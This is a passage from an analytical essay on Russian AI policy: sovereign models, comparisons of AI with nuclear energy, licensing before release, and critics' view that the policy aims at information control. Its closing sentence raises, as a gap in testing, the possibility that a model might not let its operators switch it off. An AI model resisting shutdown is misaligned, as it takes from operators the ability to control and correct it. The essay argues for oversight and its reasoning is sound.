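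The weak part of Betelin's argument is his remedy. The transformer, the design behind the Moscow assistant and most language models, is published mathematics that works the same way in any country, so a Russian network trained on similar data would be just as hard to prove stable. Betelin's underlying aim is AI that people can verify, which sovereignty does not provide. If officials accept his diagnosis but adopt only the easy half of his remedy, replacing foreign models with domestic ones, they will still have models that nobody understands.

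Several Russians have compared AI with atomic energy but drawn different lessons. Six days before Putin approved the 2019 strategy, *Kommersant* published an interview in which Alexander Vedyakhin of Sberbank called AI "nuclear fuel" for the country's future. Nocetti treats this as typical of the optimism in big business, where people expected AI to raise labour productivity by 20 to 30%. In *Russia Is a Serious Player in the AI Race*, Avetisyan and Silaev (2024) use the comparison more cautiously, noting that atomic energy brought new problems as well as new opportunities.

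If taken seriously, the comparison supports much stricter rules than Russia has. A voluntary code is not enough to start a nuclear power station. The operator needs a licence, inspectors can close the plant, and engineers must show beforehand that they can shut the reactor down, even if the main systems fail. Russia has no equivalent controls for developers of strong AI. The comparison is inexact in one respect, because inspectors can find a reactor much more easily than a copy of a model. This makes AI harder to control after release and strengthens the case for checks beforehand.

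The Moscow Times reads the whole policy as an attempt to control information. In the 2023 speech, Putin complained that Western models reflect norms of behaviour and public policy "to which we object". The Moscow Times predicted that Russia would use its BRICS chairmanship to promote AI ethics that suit authoritarian governments, and that it would end up as China's junior partner, building on Chinese models that already follow strict censorship rules.

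Later events partly support this. The 2026 law requires sovereign and national models to conform to "traditional spiritual and moral values", and Grigorenko said it was important to give Russian AI "its own color", according to Interfax. The law's national category also lets companies build on open foreign models, which could well be Chinese.

Information control explains only part of the policy. The fear of being cut off by foreign suppliers better explains the targets for graduates and supercomputers, the rules on driverless lorries and the need for Russian-made processors. The critics' reading is strongest on what officials will test. A procedure and a set of questions already exist for testing a model's values, but nobody has prepared anything similar to test whether a model will let its operators switch it off.
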